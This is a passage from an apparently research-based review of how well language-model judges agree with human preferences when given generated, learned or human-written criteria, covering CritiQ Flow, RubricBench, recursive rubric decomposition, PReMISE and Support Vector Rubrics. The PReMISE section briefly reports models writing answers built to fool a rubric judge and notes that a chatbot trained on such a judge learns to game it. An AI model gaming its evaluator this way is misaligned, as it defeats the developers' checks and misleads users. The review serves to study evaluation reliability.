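The annotators were unpaid co-authors of the paper with bachelor's or master's degrees and several years of programming experience. Guo and colleagues present the annotators' stake in the results as a reason for them to label carefully. It is also a conflict of interest, because the annotators decided which text was better and stood to benefit if the method agreed with them.

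People who have spent months working on a definition of data quality will tend to share it, and they may express it in the same terms as the papers behind the knowledge base. Programmers or mathematicians from outside the project might have chosen differently. This is a bigger worry than deliberate bias, of which there's no sign.

The raters' written guidelines also named many of the qualities that CritiQ Flow was supposed to discover, for both code and math. The code guidelines mention teaching value, readability, maintainability, useful comments, reusability and extensibility. The test therefore measures whether CritiQ Flow can recover a standard that the raters had already written down.

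This makes it especially important to test a direct judge with the guidelines pasted into its prompt, which Guo and colleagues did not do. The test would have taken a few minutes and no labelled pairs. If that judge had also agreed with the raters on about 87% of pairs, mining criteria from human preferences would have added nothing here. If it had done worse, the examples would have to contain information that the guidelines lacked. The guidelines also tell raters to use their own preferences, so there was something left to learn from the examples.

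CritiQ Flow would be more useful where people can recognise quality but haven't managed to describe it, but the test doesn't cover that situation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on general text and that it is still unclear how to guide annotators there.

### Only unanimous pairs

The three raters could answer C if two texts were of similar quality, and Guo and colleagues kept a test pair only if all three gave the same verdict. A close pair could drop out because a rater called it a tie or because the raters picked different texts, so the test set consists of pairs with a fairly clear choice.

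The paper doesn't report how many pairs were discarded, or how often the raters agreed before filtering. If, for example, the filter removed 30 of every 100 pairs, and each judge would have matched the majority on half of those, CritiQ Flow's agreement over all 100 would be 76% and the direct judge's would be 68%. CritiQ Flow's lead would shrink from 11 points to eight.

Filtering also raises the score a perfect judge could get. If individual raters are right 89% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for MT-Bench, and err independently, three who agree are right on more than 99% of pairs. A perfect judge would then score almost 100% on the CritiQ test. CritiQ Flow's 87% therefore doesn't show that it does better than a human rater, even though it is higher than the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench.

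### How precise are the results?

The test sets are two to seven times larger than the sets used for refinement, but they are still small. These are the usual 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Subject | Test pairs | Direct judge | CritiQ Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 178 | 82.0 ± 5.6 | 89.3 ± 4.5 |
| Math | 70 | 72.9 ± 10.4 | 84.6 ± 8.5 |
| Logic | 134 | 73.0 ± 7.5 | 88.1 ± 5.5 |
| Average | | 76.0 ± 4.7 | 87.3 ± 3.7 |

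Averaging five runs reduces the effect of randomness in the judge and the refinement process, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few pairs, because every run uses the same ones.

Assuming the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, the average gain of 11.4 points has a margin of error of about six points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 15.1 points on logic is also well outside its margin of 9.3. The gain of 7.3 points on code is borderline, and the gain of 11.7 on math is smaller than its margin of 13.4. The true margins are probably narrower, since both judges are likely to make mistakes on the same pairs. Calculating them would require a count of the pairs on which only one judge matched the raters, but Guo and colleagues give only the totals.

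The smaller differences in the ablation are less certain. Removing refinement, the knowledge base or voting lowered agreement by between 3.5 and 3.9 points on average, and each difference has a margin of about 5.5 under the same assumption. Each removal lowered agreement in all three subjects, so each part probably helps somewhat, but the data can't show which helps most. The gains of almost eight points from adding either the knowledge base or refinement to untested criteria are more certain.

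The number of code pairs is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report 193, but their percentages don't fit that total. The direct judge's 82.02% is 146 out of 178, whereas the closest possible scores with 193 pairs are 81.87% (158 pairs) and 82.38% (159 pairs). Averaging five runs on 193 pairs can't produce 82.02% either. All the other code percentages also fit 178, including the one for DRPO on Wizwand's leaderboard, so abstentions by one judge can't explain the mismatch.

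The figure of 193 is most likely left over from an earlier version of the test set. The difference of 15 pairs hardly affects the margin of error, but it would matter if someone had removed those pairs after seeing the results. In the worst case, if CritiQ Flow had been wrong on all 15, its agreement with human raters on code would be 82.4%.

A more serious concern is that Guo and colleagues may have used the test pairs to choose the accuracy thresholds and the number of rounds. If they did, those pairs were no longer new data. Suppose they tried five equally good settings whose scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five would look about 2.3 points better than it really was. An error of that size would leave most of the gain over the direct judge, but it is more than half the gain from voting.

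CritiQ Flow can run on only about 30 human preference pairs, but testing whether it had worked took nearly 400 more, each judged by three raters. Anyone who applies the method to a new collection will need a test set too.

### Later evidence

Both models in the CritiQ experiments date from 2024. A stronger model judging directly might score well above 76%, which would leave less room for criteria to help. But it might still misread what the raters wanted, as the 2024 models seem to have done on logic, because better reasoning doesn't reveal an unstated preference. Rerunning the test with a current model would show which effect is larger. Wizwand's leaderboard for the code test doesn't answer this question, since all five of its results date from February 2025.

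*CriterAlign* (2026), the closest later work on code, compares two answers to the same request instead of two files from a collection. A model examines cases where people and the judge decided differently, summarises how their reasons differed, and turns the summary into guidance for the judge. As in CritiQ Flow, the human decisions change only the judge's prompt, not its weights. *CriterAlign* supports the general idea that a judge can learn from its disagreements with people, but it doesn't test CritiQ's criteria, and its judge has a shared request to rely on.

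## How good are criteria that a model writes without human judgments?

Judging documents with the unrefined criteria that GPT-4o wrote for Guo and colleagues matched human raters no better than judging them directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, ran a larger test on 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a recorded preference. They had people write criteria for each request, then compared the same judge with no criteria, with its own criteria and with the human ones.

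The human criteria are yes-or-no questions, usually four to six per request. Two annotators each wrote a list from the request alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. People often include requirements that the request only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly visitors. The lists therefore contain what people expect of a good answer, but not which answer won.

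### Pairs chosen to mislead

Zhang and colleagues took their pairs from existing preference collections, where many comparisons are easy, and used filters to keep the hard ones. A pair could qualify if the request had several stated or implied requirements, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Several judge models also reasoned about each pair, and a pair could qualify if their reasoning contained at least two errors, such as invented steps or forgotten instructions.

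These filters explain how a direct judge can do worse than chance, since a judge that favors length and polish will keep choosing the worse answer. If length and polish mislead a judge on 40% of the pairs and it gets 65% of the others right, its agreement is 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%, which is about what DeepSeek-v3.2 scored without criteria.

| Judge | No criteria | Self-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
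| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Self-generated criteria helped every judge in the table, but most only slightly. DeepSeek gained 19 points, but more than half of that gain only brought it up to chance. GPT-4o mini gained 6.5 points and still finished below chance. The other five gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points, and each figure in the table has a margin of error of about three points.

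Replacing the judge's own criteria with human ones added another 22 to 28 points. If A and B were the better answer equally often, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa would be 0.21 with its own criteria and 0.65 with human ones. Only the second figure is above Arawjo's recommended minimum.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested a newer judge, GPT-5.4, on the same pairs. It agreed with the recorded preferences on 61.1% without criteria and 60.3% with its own. The effect differed by subject:

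| Subject | GPT-5.4, no criteria | GPT-5.4, self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| Science and math | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 71.0% |
| Chat | 53.1% | 55.9% |
| Safety | 56.3% | 51.2% |

The losses on code and on science and math come to about 13 and 11 pairs, so they may be partly chance, but they also have a plausible explanation. A model can turn explicit instructions into a checklist before it sees any answers, which should help with instruction following. But whether a program works often depends on a bug that nobody could have listed in advance, and a judge using a checklist may miss it.

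Generated criteria also work poorly for harmful requests, because a list of what a full answer should contain is mostly a list of harmful content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the request was to describe a real celebrity's headless body, and the generated criteria rewarded sensory detail and didn't mention refusing. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human raters on 25% to 29% of the safety pairs when it used generated criteria, compared with about 90% when it used human ones. The same model reached 50% on safety with its own criteria in the test by Sun and colleagues, so the wording of the generation prompt matters too.

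### What the generated lists leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared the lists from five generation methods with the human lists. They counted two criteria as a match only if both checked the same requirement and would accept essentially the same answers.

| Method | Criteria per request | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria that match none |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
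| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, the method that starts from broad criteria written by people, recovered the most human criteria. Longer lists tend to cover more of the human criteria, but they also contain more criteria that people didn't ask for. An average OpenRubric list has about four criteria that match something on the human list and about 11 that match nothing. If every criterion counts equally, the unmatched criteria can easily outweigh the matched ones.

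Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible without being on the human list. The matching, done by a language model, is also imperfect. People agreed with the model's decisions on 79% of a sample of 200. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators' original lists matched each other under the same strict rule, which would be a useful comparison.

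People probably write quite different criteria for the same task. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders wrote their own rubrics for the same business cases and then scored the same answers. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and scores from an automatically generated rubric were that close to a human score 40% of the time. With ten assignments and three graders each, there are only 30 pairs of human scores, so the gap amounts to about two comparisons. A generated rubric may therefore be almost as good as another person's on ordinary material, where no one has chosen the answers to mislead a judge.

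Generated criteria can go wrong on harder material, as one request in *RubricBench* shows. A user wants Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for Mongo, a database with a different query language, and handles "all the cases". No short program can do that. The human criteria require the answer to state this limit, specify which queries it supports and implement those. The generated criteria instead require a particular library, a particular programming pattern and coverage of every case.

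In one comparison, answer A converts some queries but claims to handle them all, while answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers a converter for a limited set. People preferred B, but the judge using the generated criteria chose A because B did not meet the requirement to be complete.

A model may well be able to detect that a task is impossible, but the prompt for generating criteria can steer it away from taking this into account. For example, OpenRubric's prompt asks for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request. A model that follows this instruction literally will turn an impossible demand into a criterion.

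In another example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to ask for the rate rather than guess it. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes. This case is more debatable, since many users would be happy with a clearly labelled estimate. The human criteria express a preference that a model can't simply deduce from the request.

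### More computing and human judges

Generating more samples did not close the gap between model-written and human-written criteria. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of samples from four to 32, GPT-4o mini's agreement fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed the results by about a percentage point or less. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human-written list.

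People also did badly with generated criteria. Two people with experience of evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs. They matched the recorded preference on 92% of them with human-written criteria, but on only 61% with criteria generated by Gemini. When Gemini judged the same pairs, it scored 83% and 54% respectively. So a better judge would not have solved the problem, at least if it had to follow the generated criteria.

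This small study has no condition in which people judge without criteria, so it can't show how much of the drop to 61% comes from generated criteria misleading people and how much from losing helpful human criteria.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They selected for weaknesses of models, such as faulty reasoning and a bias toward long answers, but not for weaknesses of people. This lowers the scores of direct judges and probably those of judges with self-generated criteria, but has less effect on scores with human criteria. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched people on 85% of clear verdicts without any criteria, so a 27-point gain would be impossible there. The gap is an estimate for difficult pairs of answers, not for ordinary pairs or for documents.

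Judges still make mistakes with human criteria. Six of the seven judges got 15% to 18% of the pairs wrong, and GPT-4o mini got 27% wrong. In one case, the criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every criterion, and the judge added another criterion to break the tie. Marking some criteria as essential and adding a rule for ties might prevent such errors.

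### Does clearer wording help?

Some generated criteria may name the right quality but describe it vaguely. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a model can fix this without human labels. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored news summaries, medical answers and dialogue replies one at a time. Han and Kim split each rubric into small parts and identified those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these parts after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way.

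| Rubric for summaries | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed parts rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed parts of the criteria made the judges agree more with each other. Their agreement with the experts fell slightly, but the drop was well within the margin of error. On medical answers and dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to pass the tests that Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

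A likely reason is that an unclear criterion has several possible meanings and the editor has to pick one. If "coherence" could mean smooth transitions or a logical order of facts, choosing either will make the judges agree more. But without human labels, the editor has no evidence of which meaning the experts had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, and a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made it easier for the judges to agree on the editor's wording.

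Clearer wording should still fix some simple misunderstandings. An answer meets one medical criterion only if it does not ask follow-up questions. In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked such questions, then recorded the criterion as met. Rephrasing the criterion without the negative would probably prevent this error.

Other errors may have little to do with wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often didn't change their decision when a criterion was turned into its opposite. It also found that judges' scores could be predicted to some extent from the rubric alone, without the text being judged. A judge that ignores a complete reversal is unlikely to respond properly to a subtle clarification.

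Changing other parts of the prompt can make more difference. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score student essays and chatbot answers, then compared the scores with existing human ratings, again using Kendall's tau.

On the chatbot answers, asking about each criterion in a separate call raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. With all the questions in one call, the judges leaned heavily towards answering yes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also treats interference between criteria in a shared prompt as a threat to reliability. Separate calls helped GPT-4o less on essays, where they lowered agreement on some criteria.

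Combining separate calls, extra context and three example essays (one good, one average and one poor) helped GPT-4o most on essays, raising its agreement on all 13 criteria tested. For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 with separate calls alone to 0.554. Llama gained less consistently. The test can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the context, but the examples came with human scores, so they gave the judge the kind of information that was missing from Han and Kim's rewriting.

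Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics and strict rules for combining criteria tend to reduce agreement. Under one such rule, an essay is judged better only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion, so a single error can prevent an otherwise better essay from being chosen. The evidence on complexity is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing three essay tasks that also differed in other ways.

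### Borrowing criteria from similar requests

Human-written criteria for other requests can also show a model what people expect. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B write criteria for health questions and compared them with physicians' criteria. In one version, the model saw only the question, and in another it also saw 20 similar questions with physicians' criteria for them.

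| Measure | Question alone | With similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria that match none | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |

One question comes from someone in labour at a small rural health post who asks what to do if there are complications. Given only the question, the model wrote sensible but general criteria, such as recommending a transfer to a better-equipped facility. The physicians also wanted the answer to explain what staff could do while waiting and how to respond to particular emergencies. When it also had the examples, the model wrote more practical criteria about monitoring the mother and preparing for transport. It also counted advice to transfer twice, rewarding it in one criterion and penalising its absence in another.

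The examples also brought scores closer to those from the physicians' own criteria. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.43 to 0.50, or to 0.55 when the model wrote its criteria without reasoning first. Twenty randomly chosen examples gave 0.47, so using examples from similar questions seems to help. This method needs a large set of criteria written by experts, but no verdicts on pairs of answers.

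### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

One of the more successful methods for generating criteria without human labels is Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, developed at Meta. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
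2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the proof clearly" might become "defines each variable" and "justifies the induction step".
3. A filter removes criteria that favour answers from the small model Llama 3 8B over answers from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

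The judge checks both answers against every criterion and adds up the weights of those each answer meets. The answer with the higher total wins. The weights reduce double counting:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

Σ is a matrix showing how much the results on different criteria vary together, and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same variance. The formula gives the first two weights of about 0.75 each and the third a weight of 1. Estimating Σ requires no human labels because it depends only on which answers meet which criteria.

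Adding criteria has limited value when their errors are correlated. In a simplified version of the error bound that Shen and colleagues derive, m criteria whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.25, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to 3.5, and no number is equivalent to more than four. The bound assumes that each criterion favours the better answer more often than not, which is hard to check without human labels.

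Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench's labels mark the correct answer, so only the results on PPE, which has 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, measure agreement with people.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
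| From the request and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights from Σ | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The full method improved agreement with people by 6.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.0 for Llama. Criteria written from the request alone lowered every score by 10 to 16 points, whereas on RubricBench they helped slightly. Ties may explain part of the difference, because two answers that meet every general criterion get equal totals and neither wins. Shen and colleagues don't say how they counted ties, but treating them as errors would lower the scores, possibly below 50%.

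The method uses no human verdicts on individual pairs, but it does draw on other information, including sample answers. GPT-4o scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when the samples came only from GPT-4o, and 72.4% when they came only from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was the stronger model, and JudgeBench questions have right answers, so Gemini's samples could work rather like an answer key. Most of the 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench depends on having samples from a stronger model.

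The other source is the assumption that GPT-4o's answers are better than Llama 3 8B's. This is very likely true on average, but people know it largely from tests and human votes, so the choice of models still relies on human judgment. Shen and colleagues describe the filter as a sanity check and recommend turning it off where people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal. Their ablations don't include a run without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

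The filter may be especially unhelpful on pairs where the worse answer looks better. Stronger models often write longer and better-formatted answers, so a criterion that rewards formatting could pass the filter. In *RubricBench*, the worse answer is often the one with better formatting. When Sun and colleagues ran recursive decomposition on those pairs, GPT-OSS 120B scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% it scored when it simply wrote its own criteria.

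### Results from late 2026

The newest attempt, from October 2026, did little better on these pairs. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write several rubrics and pick the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak one's. To find gaps, GPT-5.1 wrote deliberately bad answers that might still pass, then added criteria to catch them. GPT-5 mini applied the finished criteria. The method matched the recorded preference on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 58.7% for recursive decomposition and 59.3% for a coding agent free to choose its own approach.

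These differences are smaller than the standard errors, which are nearly two points. The figures also leave out pairs whose answers scored within 0.10 of each other on a scale that runs up to 1, and those pairs are probably the hardest.

*Rubricon* did better where the standard was a rubric written by experts. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models with both the generated and the expert rubrics, on tasks in finance, law, medicine, consumer advice and other fields. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 for the first drafts and 0.43 after two rounds of refinement, compared with 0.39 for recursive decomposition. Refinement without human preferences can bring a rubric closer to what experts want, although a correlation of 0.43 is modest. On two of the four benchmarks, the generator also had experts' reasoning or example answers. The researchers recommend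 that experts always review the generated rubrics.

The newest judge in these *RubricBench* results is GPT-5.4. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which had the most stable verdicts in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Direct judging improved from 40% with GPT-4o mini to 61% with GPT-5.4, while the benefit of self-generated criteria fell from 6.5 points to slightly below zero. Writing its own criteria doesn't help a model that already applies them all. Testing GPT-6 Astra without criteria, with its own criteria and with human criteria would show whether the newest models have also become better at working out what people want.

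## What do human preferences add to generated criteria?

Human preference pairs don't record why people preferred one text to the other, but a model can often name the possible reasons without human help. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) planted 16 relevant features, such as years of experience and security certifications, in 200 cover letters. They asked models how paired letters differed, grouped the answers and fitted a statistical model to them. Their method recovered all 16 features without any human verdicts.

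The letters alone can't show which of these differences an employer cares about, or how much. Human preferences can, and several methods try to turn them into criteria. The methods below, except CritiQ Flow, learn from pairs of answers, not documents.

### From verdicts to principles

In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model applies them to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with human judgments and derives principles from them. A model sees a pair of answers and the human choice, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to every pair, and can answer that a rule isn't relevant.

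The method drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes. This avoids a weakness of CritiQ Flow, where a criterion's accuracy can rise because it leads the judge to abstain.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 answer pairs that four people had each judged. They derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65, repeating this six times. GPT-4o matched the human judgments about equally often with and without the principles, presumably because its judgments already reflected most of these preferences.

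The researchers then reversed every human verdict, so that the worse answer became the preferred one. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed verdicts rose from 27% without principles to 66% with them. But simply reversing GPT-4o's verdicts without principles would have scored about 73%, so the principles captured less than the single instruction to pick the worse answer. Deriving the principles from 324 pairs instead of 65 didn't help, as agreement was 61%.

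Real raters usually fall between these extremes. The experiment suggests that preference pairs help most when raters want something the judge wouldn't choose by default, which fits CritiQ Flow's large gain on logic.

### Rubrics with and without preferences

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) compared six ways of finding a reusable rubric. Five learn from preference pairs, while the sixth, AgentEval, gets only a description of the task. Each method produced a rubric for each of four preference collections, with 1,000 pairs available for finding criteria. Three judges then applied the rubrics to up to 3,000 new pairs per collection.

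| Source of the rubric | Uses preference pairs | Average agreement | Share of criteria that apply to a typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | Yes | 68.7% | 3% |
| PReMISE, with selection by preference | Yes | 68.6% | 34% |
| AgentEval | No | 68.2% | 82% |
| AutoRule | Yes | 68.2% | 40% |
| CritiQ | Yes | 68.1% | 75% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Yes | 67.5% | 63% |
| PReMISE, without selection | Yes | 65.0% | 58% |

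The rubric written without preferences scored within half a point of the best. Auto-Rubric has 20 criteria, but fewer than one of them applied to a typical request in the one collection where Roy and colleagues measured this, so the judges probably relied mostly on their own opinion and would have done about as well with a different rubric. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, even the selected PReMISE rubric did worse than no rubric.

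CritiQ may be at a disadvantage here because it was designed for documents and produced one to ten criteria per collection instead of the usual 20.

PReMISE's results show that human preferences can help filter out criteria that don't predict which answer people prefer. PReMISE first collects criteria on which paired answers often differ. Length is one example, but people may prefer the longer answer only half the time, in which case rewarding length doesn't help a judge. The selection step therefore keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it often enough. This raised agreement by 3.6 points, though only to about the level that AgentEval reached without preferences.

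A rubric that predicts ordinary preferences can also be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. With the unselected PReMISE rubric, 46.4% of these attempts fooled the judge, according to another model that checked them. Rewriting the criteria to close loopholes cut this to 36.0% but left agreement with the recorded preferences at about 65%. Such loopholes matter if developers use the judge to train a chatbot, because the chatbot will learn to write whatever scores well.

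### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues learn how much each criterion should count, as well as the criteria themselves. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, builds one large bank of criteria and picks a few for each request:

1. GPT-OSS 120B reads a request and two answers, knowing which one people preferred. It proposes two to six specific criteria that the preferred answer meets better.
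2. The system merges similar criteria and adds them to the bank.
3. A small neural network learns from the words of each request which criteria apply to it. Each criterion also gets an overall weight.
4. The system finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each one, GPT-OSS writes a plausible answer that is worse than the preferred one, then proposes criteria that would tell them apart.
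5. The system removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful, then fits the weights again.

After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria averaging 15 words each. The name comes from support vector machines, an older method that sorts items into two classes and uses the items closest to the boundary to determine where it lies. The pairs in step 4 play a similar role.

The verdict on answers A and B depends on a margin:

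F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ is how strongly criterion i applies to the request, wᵢ is its overall weight, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict on it. The α values add up to 1 across the bank, and most are zero. The judge marks each answer as passing or failing the criterion, and zᵢ starts at 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. The judge also compares the two answers on the criterion, which adds 0.25 to zᵢ if it rates A better and subtracts 0.25 if it rates B better.

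Suppose a user asks for a short, polite email declining an invitation. Answer A is brief and answer B adds two paragraphs about future plans. With invented weights, the calculation might look like this:

| Criterion | α | w | Verdict | z | α × w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing the user didn't ask for | 0.5 | 2.0 | Only A passes | 1.25 | 1.250 |
| Polite tone | 0.3 | 1.0 | Both pass, B slightly better | −0.25 | −0.075 |
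| Gives full background | 0.2 | 0.5 | Only B passes | −1.25 | −0.125 |
| Margin | | | | | 1.050 |

The margin is positive, so A wins, although B is better on two of the three criteria. If each criterion counted equally, the z values would add up to −0.25 and B would win.

During training, the penalty for a pair is ln(1 + e^(−F)), where F is measured in favour of the answer people preferred. In this example, if people preferred A, F is 1.05 and the penalty is 0.30. If they preferred B, F is −1.05 and the penalty is 1.35, so training would shift weight away from the first criterion. A pair counts as difficult if its margin is 0.2 or less.

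On RubricBench, the hard answer pairs on which self-generated criteria did poorly, GPT-OSS 120B came within three pairs of its result with human-written criteria. Removing parts of the method shows what mattered most:

| Criteria given to GPT-OSS 120B | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Self-generated | 59.0% |
| Learned, but with equal weights | 64.3% |
| Learned weights, but criteria from asking what makes a good answer | 73.5% |
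| Learned, without the focus on difficult pairs | 77.6% |
| Learned, without the invented worse answers | 79.0% |
| Full method | 82.8% |
| Human-written for each request | 83.1% |

Weighting the criteria equally lowers performance by 18.5 points, twice as much as any other change. Asking what separates two answers produces better criteria than asking what makes an answer good, but the criteria help the judge much less without information about which ones matter.

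The bank also works with other judges. Without any retraining, it raised the average agreement of five judges from 57.4% to 80.6%.

### How far to trust the 82.8%

Sun and colleagues trained the system on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that is also one of RubricBench's sources. They removed the 1,868 training examples (4.9%) that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with one of their tests. This should remove copied text, but not similar tasks or the shared habits of HelpSteer3's raters. The system may partly have learned what those raters like, which would help less on pairs judged by other people.

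On three other benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for direct judging. Self-generated criteria scored only 78.5%, so learned criteria at least avoid that drop. The method gained 28 points on RubricBench but almost nothing on the other benchmarks, partly because RubricBench selects for pairs that mislead direct judges, while the others leave less room to improve.

The counts of selected criteria are harder to explain. On RubricBench, the system selected criteria specific to science and math only twice and criteria specific to code only 32 times. Yet agreement was 18 points higher on science and math and 24 points higher on code than with self-generated criteria. Safety criteria made up almost a third of all selections, although only 80 of the 1,147 pairs concern safety. The counts may be wrong, since they add up to 45,693, while six criteria per pair would give 6,882.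 If they are right, the gains on code came from criteria that aren't specific to code.

A single criterion, chosen from the request alone, was enough for 81.5% agreement. That would be surprising for pairs that supposedly need several specific criteria. Training an ordinary reward model on the same HelpSteer3 pairs would help explain this result, as would testing on hard pairs from a collection not used in training. Sun and colleagues did test a reward model, which scored 61.0%, but it was trained on different data.

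Agreement on safety was 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human-written criteria, a difference of only seven pairs because the safety set is small. A plausible cause is that only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, since HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which one answer properly refuses.

The learned and human-written criteria also fail on mostly different pairs. Each set was right on about 150 pairs that the other got wrong, and both were wrong on only 42. For example, when a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the judge using the learned criteria ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because none of those criteria checked whether the answer had done the task. A judge using both sets might therefore do better than one using either alone, although Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

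### Guidance from past disagreements

*CriterAlign* uses human votes to correct the judge's priorities. Its main test set, BigCodeReward, contains pairs of programs written for the same request, often with their output or screenshots. People voted for one of the two programs or for a tie. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, can read text and images.

A model first reads the request and both programs, then writes 16 to 20 criteria. The judge compares the programs on each one, with ties and "insufficient evidence" allowed. If a criterion produces a tie, the model tries to split it into two narrower ones. The judge then repeats the comparisons with the programs in reverse order, and the system drops any verdict that changes. Finally, the judge reads the remaining verdicts and picks a winner or declares a tie. This last step has no fixed formula, so one serious bug can outweigh several advantages in style.

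The guidance comes from about 950 separate pairs. For each pair, the judge gives a verdict with reasons. A model also guesses why people voted as they did, based on their overall vote and their votes on aspects such as correctness and design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads these records, describes where the judge's priorities differ from people's, and writes general guidance plus extra guidance for six types of task, such as games and web pages.

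| Setup | Agreement on 3,785 pairs |
|---|---|
| Direct judge | 60.4% |
| Criteria, each program scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, programs compared | 61.8% |
| … with tied criteria split | 62.2% |
| … and general guidance | 63.6% |
| … and order-dependent verdicts dropped | 64.6% |
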